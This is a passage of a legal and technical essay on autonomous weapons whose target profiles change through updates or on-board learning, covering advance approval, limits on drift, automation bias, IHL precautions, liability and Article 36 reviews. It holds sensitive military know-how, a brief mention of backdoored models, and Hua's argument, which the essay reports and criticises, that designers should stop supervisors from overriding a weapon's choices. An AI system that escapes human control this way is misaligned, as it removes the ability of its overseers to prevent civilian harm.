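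The wording of the permitted changes matters because a weapons plan that allowed "improvements in recognition" would permit almost any retraining. The European Union's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define them.

Medicine also has advantages that warfare lacks. Doctors can often find out later whether a patient had the disease, whereas nobody may ever identify a vehicle that a drone has destroyed. Diseases don't deliberately change their appearance to defeat the software, as an enemy can by repainting its vehicles. The FDA is independent of the companies whose plans it authorises, while a ministry that reviews its own weapons has an interest in getting them to the front. The medical model can show how to organise advance approval, but its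 record can't establish that the same procedure would be safe for weapons.

### Limiting what an update may do

Approving changes in advance depends on setting a limit that people can check. The easiest limit to check is one on how much the parameters may change. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within such a limit. An inspector can verify the proof without seeing the parameters. For GPT-2, a small language model, producing the proof took about six minutes and checking it took about a hundredth of a second.

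However, limiting how much a profile's parameters can change is a poor way to limit its behaviour. If the parameters move by at most ε, the score changes by at most L × ε, where L measures how strongly the score can respond to changes in the parameters. With ε = 0.01 and L = 50, a score could change by 0.5, enough to take a civilian lorry from 0.1 to 0.6, above a threshold of 0.5. The actual change may be much smaller, but the parameter limit alone doesn't rule out a change this large.

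*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) presents a method for computing a region of parameter values within which a model is certain to keep stated properties of its behaviour. Developers can retrain the model freely within that region, but the guarantee covers only the stated properties. A developer could require the model to keep rejecting the buses in a test set, but cannot specify every vehicle that it must reject.

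Usama and Qadir offer a statistical way to limit behaviour. Before training, the developer declares a region E of inputs on which the model's decisions may change, such as pictures of tanks under nets. Testers then measure the leakage, λ, which is the share of decisions that change everywhere else:

λ = P(old decision ≠ new decision | x is outside E).

The testers need to know which inputs lie outside E, but they don't need the correct answer for each one. The developer has to fix E in advance. Otherwise the developer could draw E around whatever changed and report no leakage.

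Ordinary updates can change a model's answers outside the subject they were meant to affect. Usama and Qadir trained a language model with about 7 billion parameters on medical questions and tested it on multiple-choice questions from 11 fields. After training, the model changed 22.1% of its answers on medical questions and 9.9% of its answers elsewhere. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a test of average accuracy would not have revealed how many answers had changed.

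When training also penalised the new model for departing from the old model's answers on unlabelled examples, leakage fell to between a third and a seventh of its previous level for several kinds of update. Testers could then confirm that leakage was below 5% with a few hundred to a few thousand cases. The updates kept their large intended changes, but one of two models lost part of a small medical gain.

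A multiple-choice answer resembles a decision to match or reject a vehicle, but nobody has shown that the method works as well for target recognition. A limit of 5% would also be far too loose, because in an area with 2,000 civilian vehicles it would allow up to 100 decisions to change, possibly all from "reject" to "match". A much tighter limit may be hard to verify, because processing the questions in different groups changed 0.7% of the unmodified model's answers through tiny rounding differences. Weapons that always run the same calculation on the same hardware might avoid these differences.

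An average can also hide a complete change in how a model treats a small group. If ambulances make up 2% of civilian vehicles, a model could start to match all of them without exceeding a 5% limit on leakage. People would need separate limits for ambulances, buses and any other group they particularly want to protect, with enough test cases for each. For a weapon, they should also count changes from "reject" to "match" separately from changes from "match" to "reject".

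Small changes can also add up. After 52 weekly updates, each with leakage of up to 1%, as many as 52% of decisions outside all the declared regions could differ from the original profile's. American law partly guards against this for medical devices. A manufacturer that uses an older device as the standard for a new one must compare the new device with the older device as the FDA authorised it, before any changes made under its plan. Weapons testers could likewise compare every update with both the previous week's version and the version that officials last reviewed in full.

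A useful limit on a learned profile can be set as measured match rates for named groups under stated conditions, but such a limit does not cover everything the weapon might strike. The exception is a rule that the weapon fires only if both the old and the new profile match, because the change then cannot make it fire on any sensor reading that the old profile would have rejected.

### When a person's approval is a real check

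An official's approval adds to the tests only if the official can notice a problem in a version that passed them and refuse to sign. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, gives some indication of how well people do this.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice that the experimenters said came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

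In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all AI trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimated rates when the AI's advice was wrong were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish this, and the public took part three years before the cadets.

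The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% compared with 4.6%). The experimenters varied this description independently of whether the advice was correct, so it was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, although Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. An official who reads that a new version has been "extensively tested" may be similarly reassured, even if the tests used the wrong vehicles.

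Other research suggests that automation bias depends on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online volunteers judged matters they had no stake in. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathologists worked with AI advice, found that time pressure may make errors worse without making them more common.

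None of these experiments tested the approval of a weapon update, which may take hours instead of seconds. An official may also grow less careful after dozens of versions have passed without trouble. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when people worked with consistently accurate systems than when accuracy varied.

An official who can't usefully look through 3,000 test images every week could examine only those on which the old and new versions of the profile disagree. If the versions disagree on 3% of the images, the official could examine all 90 in an hour and a half, at a minute each, and see that green lorries now match. The official also needs the authority to refuse the new version, and units need an older version they can keep using, since a refusal would otherwise leave them without a working weapon.

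Armed forces could test the approval step by occasionally submitting a version with a known fault and recording whether the official stops it. They would need many trials for strong evidence. Even if an official caught all of ten planted faults, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of faults the official would miss would be 26%.

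## What the commander must be able to judge before an attack

After an official approves a new version of a target profile, a commander still has to decide whether the law allows a particular attack with it. Even a version that passed every test may be unlawful to use beside a busy road.

### Duties that depend on the profile

Five duties in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I depend on knowing what the weapon will strike. The rule numbers in the table come from a 2005 ICRC study of customary law, which binds states through their general practice even if they have not joined a treaty.

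| Duty | Article | Customary rule | How a changed profile can upset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify that targets are military objectives | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | The weapon may match a kind of object that nobody considered |
| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Another weapon may now be the safer choice |
| Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14, 18 | More civilians may be near the targets, or the attack may achieve less |
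| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 57(2)(b) | 19 | Nobody may notice the change in time |
| Never attack indiscriminately | 51(4) | 11–13 | The commander may not know what can trigger the weapon |

The duty to verify applies to the specific object the weapon is about to strike. Sari points out that a commander can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on such an object, and confirming that the target is such an object. With the Harpy, people make the legal decision before launch, and the munition carries out much of the other three parts.

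Attackers must do everything practicable in the circumstances to verify that a target is lawful, but they need not be certain. States disagree about how sure attackers must then be. According to Sari, under Britain's manual an object gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the object be more likely than not a lawful target, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty.

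In the earlier example with 20 armoured and 2,000 civilian vehicles, a rise in the false-match rate from 0.5% to 2% cuts the armoured share of matches from 66% to 32%. A typical match is then more likely to be a civilian vehicle than a lawful target. The manuals don't express their standards as percentages, and a commander may have other information, such as a report that civilians have left the area. But an unnoticed change could cause an attack to fall below the Norwegian standard. The French and Spanish standards would probably have ruled out even the original profile in that area.

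Verification is meant to prevent strikes on the wrong target, such as a bus mistaken for a tank, while the proportionality rule protects civilians near a lawful target. A change to the target profile can therefore undermine the commander's proportionality assessment without causing any false matches. Suppose a weapon recognises only tanks in the open, and the commander expects it to strike 15 of them with no civilians nearby. During the flight it learns to recognise tanks under nets, and five of these each stand beside a different farmhouse with four civilians inside. Every strike would still hit a tank, but the attack now endangers 20 civilians whom the commander did not consider.

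A change to the profile can also reduce the military advantage of an attack. The ICRC accepts that a commander who sends autonomous munitions against radars, as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, may value each strike by what it contributes to the whole attack. If a change stops the munitions from attacking eight of ten radars, the other two strikes may achieve very little, while the harm each one causes to nearby civilians stays the same. The legal test is what the commander could foresee, so an unforeseeable change would not make the assessment unlawful in hindsight. But a commander who knew that the profile might narrow had to allow for that possibility.

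The duty to choose the least harmful means may rule out an autonomous weapon. The ICRC argues that a commander may have to use another weapon instead if doing so is feasible and would let a person intervene to reduce harm to civilians. A commander choosing between two autonomous weapons may have to use the one that people can quickly deactivate. If the choice is between a weapon with a frozen target profile and one that keeps learning, the commander would likewise have to compare the civilian harm expected from each, but the harm from the second is hard to estimate without knowing what it will learn.

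The duty to cancel or suspend an attack begins when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. An operator who can see only the weapon's position and its strikes may not learn that its threshold has drifted until it hits something civilian. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. Where they cannot, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself. For a weapon that learns, useful monitoring would also have to cover the target profile, for instance by alerting the operator whenever the threshold moves by more than a set amount.

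An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC gives two examples. In one, a commander sends a weapon against troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the other, the commander does not know what, if anything, besides military vehicles could trigger the weapon. The second attack is unlawful because the commander does not know this, even if the weapon happens to strike only military vehicles.

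Another customary rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, judged by their normal or expected use. The ICRC thinks this ban would probably cover machine-learning weapons whose functioning can change during an attack so that they apply force in ways the user did not foresee.

States outside the protocol, including the United States, are bound by these duties only as customary law. Hughes cites a 2007 reply in which American officials objected to the methods of the ICRC's study. But Sari treats the duty to verify as customary law, and the American manual also directs attackers to confirm that an object is the intended target. The manual requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation.

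Treaty and custom treat doubt differently. The protocol presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and makes a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian use. The more general requirement, as the ICRC describes it, is that the attacker assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. A non-party could therefore accept more doubt from a profile than a party could, but both would need to know how much doubt the profile leaves.

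### From profile A to profile B

The case against unapproved changes has five steps.

1. Before an attack, the commander must judge whether the law allows the strikes that the weapon may make.
2. The commander does not choose the individual objects, so the judgement has to be about a profile, in a certain area and for a certain time.
3. The commander makes that judgement about profile A.
4. After activation, the weapon changes its profile and applies profile B.
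5. The judgement therefore does not cover the attack.

Moyes made this argument in the August 2019 paper for Article 36. The same reasoning applies if a technician loads profile B while the commander believes the weapon has profile A, but then someone can tell the commander before launch.

The last step does not always follow. Profiles A and B will usually overlap, and if the weapon strikes a tank that matches both, the commander has already considered a strike of that kind. The argument applies most directly to objects that match B but not A.

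A frozen profile can raise a similar problem, because the objects that match it can change. A lorry may start to match after standing in the sun, and few people would think that this alone invalidates the commander's judgement. The ICRC asks commanders to allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances between activation and strike. A commander who can allow for objects heating up might also be able to allow for how a learning rule will change the profile.

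What matters is how much the commander can find out in advance. Testers can measure how often lorries match on hot afternoons, and a weather forecast tells the commander whether to expect one. What a learning weapon comes to match may depend on which vehicles it passes on the way, and nobody can forecast that as easily. But designers can sometimes limit the possibilities. Let E be a set of sensor readings that contains every profile the weapon could reach during the mission:

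B ⊆ E for every reachable profile B.

If the commander has good grounds to believe that the weapon could lawfully strike anything in the area whose reading falls within E, that judgement covers those strikes whichever profile the weapon ends up using. In the earlier example of the drifting threshold, the learning rule could lower the threshold from 7 to the civilian average of 4, so E would include about half of all civilian vehicles. If the designers kept the threshold from falling below 6.5, E would be much smaller. If the weapon fired only when a reading matched both the original and the current profile, E would be no larger than A.

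The fifth step therefore needs a qualification. The judgement covers the attack only if the commander had grounds to accept every profile the weapon might come to apply. Three kinds of change show how much this qualification allows.

A small refinement may be acceptable. For example, the weapon might correct its images for fog, within limits that testers have checked, and still match tanks and reject buses. This changes which readings count as a match but not which objects do, and the commander's judgement was ultimately about objects. In the farmhouse example, however, learning to recognise tanks under nets put 20 more people in danger, even though the class was still "tank". Whether a refinement is small in the legal sense depends on what is near the newly matched objects, and the commander cannot tell that from the size of the change in the parameters or the name of the class.

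Adding a new class of target is much harder to justify. Tanks and warships are military objectives by nature, so their status rarely changes between launch and strike. The ICRC notes that a civilian lorry carrying soldiers to the front is a military objective only while the enemy uses it in this way. If a weapon detects soldiers climbing out of a lorry and adds that model to its targets, it may then strike lorries of the same model that carry only civilian goods. Even a perfect lorry detector would not prevent this, because the mistake is treating all such lorries as lawful targets. The argument from A to B applies in full unless the commander considered lorries before launch and accepted strikes on them in that area.

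A change that reduces false matches is the hardest case for the argument. If the weapon only removes objects from its profile, the commander has already considered everything that remains, although the attack may achieve less. But a change can also add new false matches while reducing the total number. Suppose profile A matches 40 of 2,000 civilian vehicles and profile B matches 10, four of which are ambulances that A would have rejected. The commander never considered a strike on those ambulances, yet profile B endangers 30 fewer civilian vehicles.

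The law seems unlikely to prefer profile A here, since the commander has a duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm. If developers had offered profile B before launch and reported the four ambulances, the commander might have had to choose B, and could have kept the weapon away from the hospital. When the weapon makes the same change in flight, the commander has no chance to take that precaution. B's legal advantage is therefore a stronger reason to test and approve it as an update than to let the weapon find it by itself.

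Moyes also warns in the Article 36 paper against relying on software to protect civilians. If commanders expect a weapon to recognise ambulances and hold fire, they may use it in places they would otherwise have avoided. Civilians would then be responsible for making themselves recognisable to a sensor. Moyes suggests a rule that commanders, when making legal judgements, must not assume that a weapon will identify civilians and avoid harming them. Under this rule, a commander could welcome a reduction in false matches but could not rely on it when planning the attack.

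### Whether a person must make each judgement

The argument from A to B assumes that a person must complete the legal judgement before launch. The ICRC defends this assumption in a position paper first published in October 2025. It reasons that people must finish their assessment by activation, because the rules on attacks are addressed to people and nobody intervenes in an autonomous weapon's choice of target after that point. The paper treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, and compares this with a treaty protocol on mines that applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. Because the commander must consider all possible strikes in advance, the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration.

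Sari thinks that before activation is too early for much of this judgement, because the weapon has not yet found an object to verify. If only people may make legal determinations, and they must make all of them before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would therefore let a weapon carry out parts of verification if it can meet the legal standard set for people. If people can feasibly do a task with greater confidence than the weapon, they must generally do it themselves.

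The ICRC's position can be partly defended because it requires the commander only to choose conditions in which anything that could trigger the weapon would be a lawful target, not to identify each object beforehand. That may be possible in a desert but is rarely possible in a town, which is one reason the ICRC wants to restrict these weapons to places without civilians.

If Sari is right, a gap between the commander's judgement and the object struck exists with every autonomous weapon, including one with a frozen profile, so the gap alone doesn't show why a profile that changes is worse. Sari's own account suggests a reason. People fix the lawful categories and the required level of certainty before launch, and the weapon looks for individual objects that meet them. Sari discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose manufacturer advertises that it learns the characteristics of targets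 before a strike, though this may mean only ordinary training. But Sari argues that a weapon would blur the line between applying a legal category and making a new one if it adjusted the features that define its profile or the certainty it requires, and the required certainty does change when a threshold drifts.

On this view, nobody can fully assess proportionality either until the weapon has found a target. Sari sees three ways to deal with that. The weapon can pass the information to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, but current systems are not good enough. Or it can hold fire whenever civilians or civilian objects may be at risk, which makes it less useful. Designers could have the weapon consult a person whenever an object matches the changed profile (B) but not the approved one (A).

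Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, rejects the assumption more completely. Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require human judgement in selecting targets, and that states' views vary too widely to establish such a requirement in some other way. Jensen adds that future weapons, including those that use machine learning to adjust how they make decisions, might carry out the analysis as well as people, or better. The wording of Article 57 gives this view some support, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but does not specify what tools they may use.

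Yet accepting Jensen's view would not make an unexamined change lawful. If the weapon performs the analysis, it does so partly through its profile, and it may do so less well with profile B than with profile A. Those who launch the weapon still need grounds to believe that the analysis will be adequate. A state could reject any general requirement for human judgement in each selection and still prohibit weapons from making untested changes to their profiles.

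Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, defends weapons that learn during use. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians, and in Hua's view human control matters only as a means to that end. If a weapon can process more information than its operator, and do so faster, human approval before each attack may add nothing or even do harm. In one example, the weapon plans to strike target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties, but a supervisor redirects it to target Y because Y looks more clearly lawful. The article says Y would cause fewer than ten casualties, but this is evidently a slip, since the argument works only if Y causes more. Hua argues that in such a case the duty of care would require designers to keep the supervisor from interfering.

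Hua adopts the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test that a weapon is lawful if its users can reasonably predict that it will comply with the law. Hua adds that designers must make compliance as likely as feasible. Users would not have to predict the weapon's every choice, just as someone can expect a strong chess program to win without knowing its moves. Hua also wants testers to try the weapon with different operators, because some may show automation bias and others may override a sound decision that looks strange to them.

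Hua warns persuasively against assuming that more human control always protects civilians. But the argument supports on-board learning only if the weapon's compliance remains predictable after it changes, and the experiments on self-labelling give little reason to expect this. Hua relies on the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself. The program could learn from its mistakes because every game of Go ends with a known winner, but a weapon may never receive data showing whether the vehicle it destroyed was civilian. Hua also concludes that human control may be most meaningful during design, testing and verification. That conclusion fits an update between missions better than on-board learning.

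### Who answers for a strike after an unapproved change

If a weapon's target profile changes without approval and the weapon destroys a civilian bus, whether anyone has committed a war crime depends largely on what they knew. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. A person knows of a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

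A commander who reasonably believed that the weapon still had profile A probably meets neither condition. A commander who learned that the weapon had begun to match buses, and could have stopped it but did not, may meet both. A commander who knew that the profile could change and still launched the weapon near a busy road was reckless, but on the usual reading Article 30 does not cover recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians in the Galić case, so the answer may depend on the court.

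Hua expects unpredictable weapons to make criminal liability difficult to establish, because commanders generally answer for consequences that they could reasonably foresee. But whether a consequence is foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Anyone who understood the learning rule could have foreseen that the weapon might come to match civilian vehicles, even though nobody could have foreseen that the fifth truck on a certain road would lower the threshold enough to include a particular bus.

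An attack can break the law of armed conflict even if no one committed a crime, and ignorance is a poor defence against that charge. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the commander launches a weapon without knowing what besides the intended target could trigger it. A commander's ignorance may therefore make the attack unlawful even though it protects the commander from conviction.

Superiors can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This normally requires a subordinate who committed a crime. If the operator is innocent because nobody knew the target profile had changed, there may be no crime for the superior to answer for. Hua reports that the legal scholar Peter Margulies has proposed treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. Hughes cites another scholar, Christopher Ford,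 who compares a commander who can't control an autonomous weapon to one who lets drunk or unstable soldiers operate. Neither idea is settled law. A superior who orders units to use an untested version may still be responsible for that order.

Developers and technicians are further from the attack. According to Sari, British doctrine gives the duty to take precautions to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers. Hughes notes that Boothby has suggested extending the duty, for autonomous attacks, to those who evaluate intelligence, set the search area and the targets, or enter this information into the weapon. A technician who loads an unapproved version just before a mission might fall within this group. A company engineer who lowered the threshold months earlier is harder to include. An engineer who deliberately made a weapon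 strike civilians could face prosecution, but a careless one would more likely face dismissal or a claim under national law.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that a particular person intended the harm. Because soldiers launched the weapon, the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the contractor or the software that changed the profile.

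There must still have been a violation. The duty to verify requires a state to do everything feasible, but it does not guarantee the right result. If an enemy had hidden a backdoor in the model that no feasible test would have revealed, the state might have broken no rule when the weapon struck the bus. The state would have a much weaker case if it had let the weapon learn during use without testing what it might learn to match, or had replaced a version without telling the commander.

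## When a changed profile needs a new legal review

A commander relies on lawyers who judged, perhaps years earlier, whether armed forces could lawfully use the weapon at all. If engineers or the weapon itself have since changed the target profile, lawyers may have to review the weapon again.

### What a weapons review decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A party that buys a weapon abroad must therefore review it, even if the seller's lawyers have already done so.

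The treaty does not prescribe who conducts the review or what procedure they follow. Reviewers traditionally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. They normally leave the rules on particular attacks to commanders, because people choose the targets of a weapon such as a rifle. An autonomous weapon performs part of the target selection, so Boothby argues that its reviewers must also ask whether the technology, used as intended, allows an attacker to comply with the rules on targeting.

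To answer that question, the reviewer has to decide how well the weapon must perform. Some commentators want it to do at least as well as a trained human operator. If the reviewer states the standard precisely, testers can check the next version against it after a change. They can do this with an error limit such as "no more than 0.5% of civilian vehicles in open country by day", but not with "reliable recognition of armour".

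More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but researchers have found evidence of reviews in only a handful. Others may conduct them in secret. A state that never reviewed the original weapon is unlikely to review a new version of its software.

The legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja concluded in 2018 that the duty to conduct reviews had not become customary law, so on that view it binds only the protocol's parties. Some non-parties conduct reviews anyway. The United States began reviewing weapons before the protocol existed, and Israel has described its review procedure to other states in Geneva. Non-parties have a practical reason to conduct reviews, because customary rules on attacks still bind them and a review can reveal that a weapon cannot be used in compliance with those rules.

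### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 does not define "new". In the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, new weapons include existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function and weapons that change after passing a review. States known to conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if its behaviour has changed in a way that may matter legally.

The size of a software change, such as the number of parameters that differ, is a poor guide to whether a profile needs a new legal review, because a tiny change can have large effects. A developer who lowers the threshold for a match changes one number among millions, but the weapon may then match several times as many civilian vehicles.

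A huge change can also have no effect. Engineers can shuffle the units within a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, so that most of the parameters end up in different places. If θ′ is the shuffled set, then

s(x; θ′) = s(x; θ) for every x.

A comparison of the two files would suggest a new model, although every image gets the same score as before.

A better test looks at the effects of the change. Suppose the original review accepted a maximum false-match rate f(g, c) for each group of objects g, such as buses or ambulances, under each set of conditions c. A new version stays within that limit if

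F(g, c) ≤ f(g, c) for every g and c that the review covered.

The review would also need limits on the detection rate. If the rate falls, an attack may achieve too little to justify the harm to people near the targets. If it rises, the weapon may strike tanks in places that the reviewer did not consider, as in the example of the tanks beside farmhouses.

Applying this test requires measuring the new version first, so officials have to order many of the measurements that another review would examine. The test can therefore save lawyers time, but it saves testers very little, since they may still need hundreds of vehicles for each group and set of conditions. A developer's description of an update as "minor" can't replace these measurements, because the developer may not know which errors are new.

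The table applies the test to the main kinds of change.

| Change | Extent of the software change | Possible effect on strikes | Is a new review needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | One number | Removes objects, so attacks may achieve less | Usually not |
| Lower threshold | One number | Adds objects | Yes, if match rates exceed the accepted limits |
| Retrained model with the same classes | Potentially every parameter | Adds some objects and removes others | Depends on the measured effects |
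| Added target class | Possibly one entry in a list | Adds a whole category | Yes, unless the original review covered that category |
| On-board learning | Parameters or threshold, after launch | May add objects that nobody tested | Yes, before launch, covering every profile the weapon could reach |

Whether a lorry is a lawful target usually depends on how the enemy is using it, so a lawyer cannot judge an added class such as lorries by measurement alone. The lawyer might approve the class only for places where no civilian lorries are present.

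The effects test also covers changes that do not involve software. If a force takes a weapon that lawyers approved for the desert and uses it in a town, the profile is the same but the review no longer matches how the weapon is used. An update that makes a weapon match more buses, however, may make no legal difference if lawyers have approved the weapon only for use on the open sea.

### The circular case

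On-board learning creates a further difficulty, which Moyes identified in the August 2019 paper for Article 36, the British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision. States in the Geneva talks had generally argued that a weapon needs another review if its functioning changes significantly. Moyes describes how someone could satisfy that rule and still avoid the review:

1. Lawyers review a weapon that can change its own target profile, and they accept this ability as part of its design.
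2. In use, the weapon changes its profile.
3. The weapon is doing what the lawyers approved, so nobody has modified it.
4. Since there is no modification, there is no need for another review.

The weapon then strikes using a profile that no reviewer has examined. Moyes calls this reasoning "highly erosive of the intent and purpose" of reviews, because what counts as a target is central to any legal understanding of the weapon.

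The reasoning uses "the weapon" in two senses. In step 1 it means a device with a learning rule, and that device stays the same. But Article 36 requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use, which depends on what the weapon strikes, and its current profile determines that. A reviewer who has examined only the learning rule and the starting profile has not determined whether the law would prohibit using the weapon with later profiles.

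The conclusion in step 4 would be sound if the reviewer had shown that every profile the weapon could reach would be lawful in the approved conditions. The circular case is therefore an objection to approving a capacity to change without limits. It also applies to updates. If lawyers approve "the weapon and its future software", an engineer can say that each new version is already covered, even though nobody has examined it.

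### Reviewing the learning process and its limits

One reply is to review the learning process itself. To Boothby, a weapon that learns to detect civilians and civilian objects more reliably seems acceptable, but one that can loosen limits based on targeting law does not. For weapons between these extremes, Boothby wants tests to establish how the design restricts learning and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law.

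A profile can become more reliable on average and still start to match ambulances, so better average reliability doesn't by itself make a change acceptable. A reviewer would have to require improvement for each protected group as well as overall.

Another way to decide whether a change needs a new review is to check whether it alters the weapon's goal. A gun that learns to aim ahead of a moving vehicle gets better at hitting the same targets, so it might not need another review as long as the risk to civilians doesn't rise. But this test is little help with target profiles. If the goal is "strike armour", a weapon that learns a broader definition of armour still has the same goal but will strike different things.

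Limits on the profile are more useful. If a drifting threshold can never fall below 6.5, lawyers can review the weapon as though its threshold were already 6.5. But a neural network that adjusts many parameters may be able to reach far too many profiles to test. In that case, the practical choices are to allow only learning that narrows the approved profile, or only small corrections, such as for fog, whose effects testers can check.

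### Repeating reviews through the weapon's life

Another reply is to keep reviewing the weapon after it enters service. The legal scholars Vestner and Rossi describe growing support for such checks, which engineers call runtime verification. Officials would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios, developers would monitor it in use, and regulators would re-evaluate it when its behaviour changed.

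The difficulty is timing. Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and it ties the review to study, development, acquisition or adoption, all of which normally come before a weapon is used. If lawyers examine a learned profile only at the next scheduled check, the weapon may already have used it. To avoid that gap, each review has to cover every profile the weapon could reach before the following one. Let review k take place at time t(k), and let E(k) be the set of sensor readings that the reviewers accept as possible triggers. The condition is

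P(t) ⊆ E(k) whenever t(k) ≤ t < t(k+1),

where P(t) is the profile at time t.

The example of the drifting threshold shows how demanding this is. Suppose the weapon gives each new reading a weight of 0.001, and reviewers accept any threshold down to 6.5. In the worst case, every vehicle reads barely above the current threshold, which lies halfway between the armour average a and the civilian average of 4. Each reading then multiplies the distance between the averages by 0.9995:

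a(t+1) − 4 = 0.9995 × (a(t) − 4).

The distance starts at 6. After 365 readings it has shrunk to 5, and the threshold has reached 6.5. If the weapon learns from ten pictures a second, the reviewers would have to repeat their review every 36 seconds. No lawyer can review the weapon that often, so it would have to stop learning when it reached the limit. The protection would then come from the limit in the design rather than from repeated reviews.

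Reviewing changed profiles also poses practical problems. Each munition may have learned a different profile, and reviewers may not be able to reach every munition during a battle. Software could report when a profile has changed enough to need attention, but this would require a reliable threshold, and jamming may block the report.

Repeated review works much better for updates, because people can examine each version before anyone loads it. Adopting a new version can count as adopting a modified weapon, which keeps the review preventive. If versions arrive every week, lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, and individually review only the versions outside that range.

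Either approach needs someone to monitor the weapon in service. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, but reviewers would have little evidence for a repeat review if nobody collected data on the weapon in use.

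### Refusing approval

A reviewer could also refuse to approve any weapon that changes its target profile in use. Article 36 arguably supports a refusal when the change has no known limits. The article requires the state to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful, and a reviewer who can't tell what the weapon will strike has no basis for deciding this.

But one state's refusal doesn't bind any other. Moyes points out in the August paper that weapons reviews are purely national and that reviewers apply only existing law. No treaty expressly addresses whether a weapon may develop its own target profiles, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same design. This is why Moyes wants an international prohibition as well as reviews.

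Refusing every weapon whose target profile can change after approval would also rule out harmless adjustments, such as correcting images for fog. A state could allow these corrections by refusing only weapons whose possible changes nobody can limit and test, though it might prefer a blanket rule, which is easier to enforce.

### What the American directive requires

The United States has a public text that deals with modifications in some detail, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its rules do not mention machine learning by name, but they require several checks when a weapon changes:

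- **Legal review.** The armed services must ensure that lawyers review the intended modification of a weapon as well as its purchase. The directive sets no minimum size for a modification.
- **Testing.** After initial operational testing, any further change must go through suitable testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must also identify new "operating states".
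- **Senior review.** A modified autonomous weapon needs fresh approval from senior officials, before development and again before fielding, if it differs so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The relevant differences are in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or the enemy countermeasures it is expected to face.

The rule on senior review was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, calls it "particularly consequential" in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

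An added target class changes the target set, so it would probably need a new senior review unless the earlier approval had covered it. Retraining or a new threshold changes how the algorithm behaves, but the directive does not define how much difference is substantial. It defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. A model's parameters might fit that definition, but the text is unclear. If they do, retraining would create a new state and could lead to more tests.

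On-board learning fits the directive worst, because officials have to approve a modified version before fielding, but a weapon that learns in flight produces its new version afterwards. The wording on the scope of the earlier approval also allows the circular case. If senior officials approved a weapon "with continuous learning", someone could argue that their approval covers every later profile. The directive does provide some protection. It requires weapons to operate within limits of time and area, and it requires a monitoring system to be in place before fielding to detect changes in the environment, data or use.

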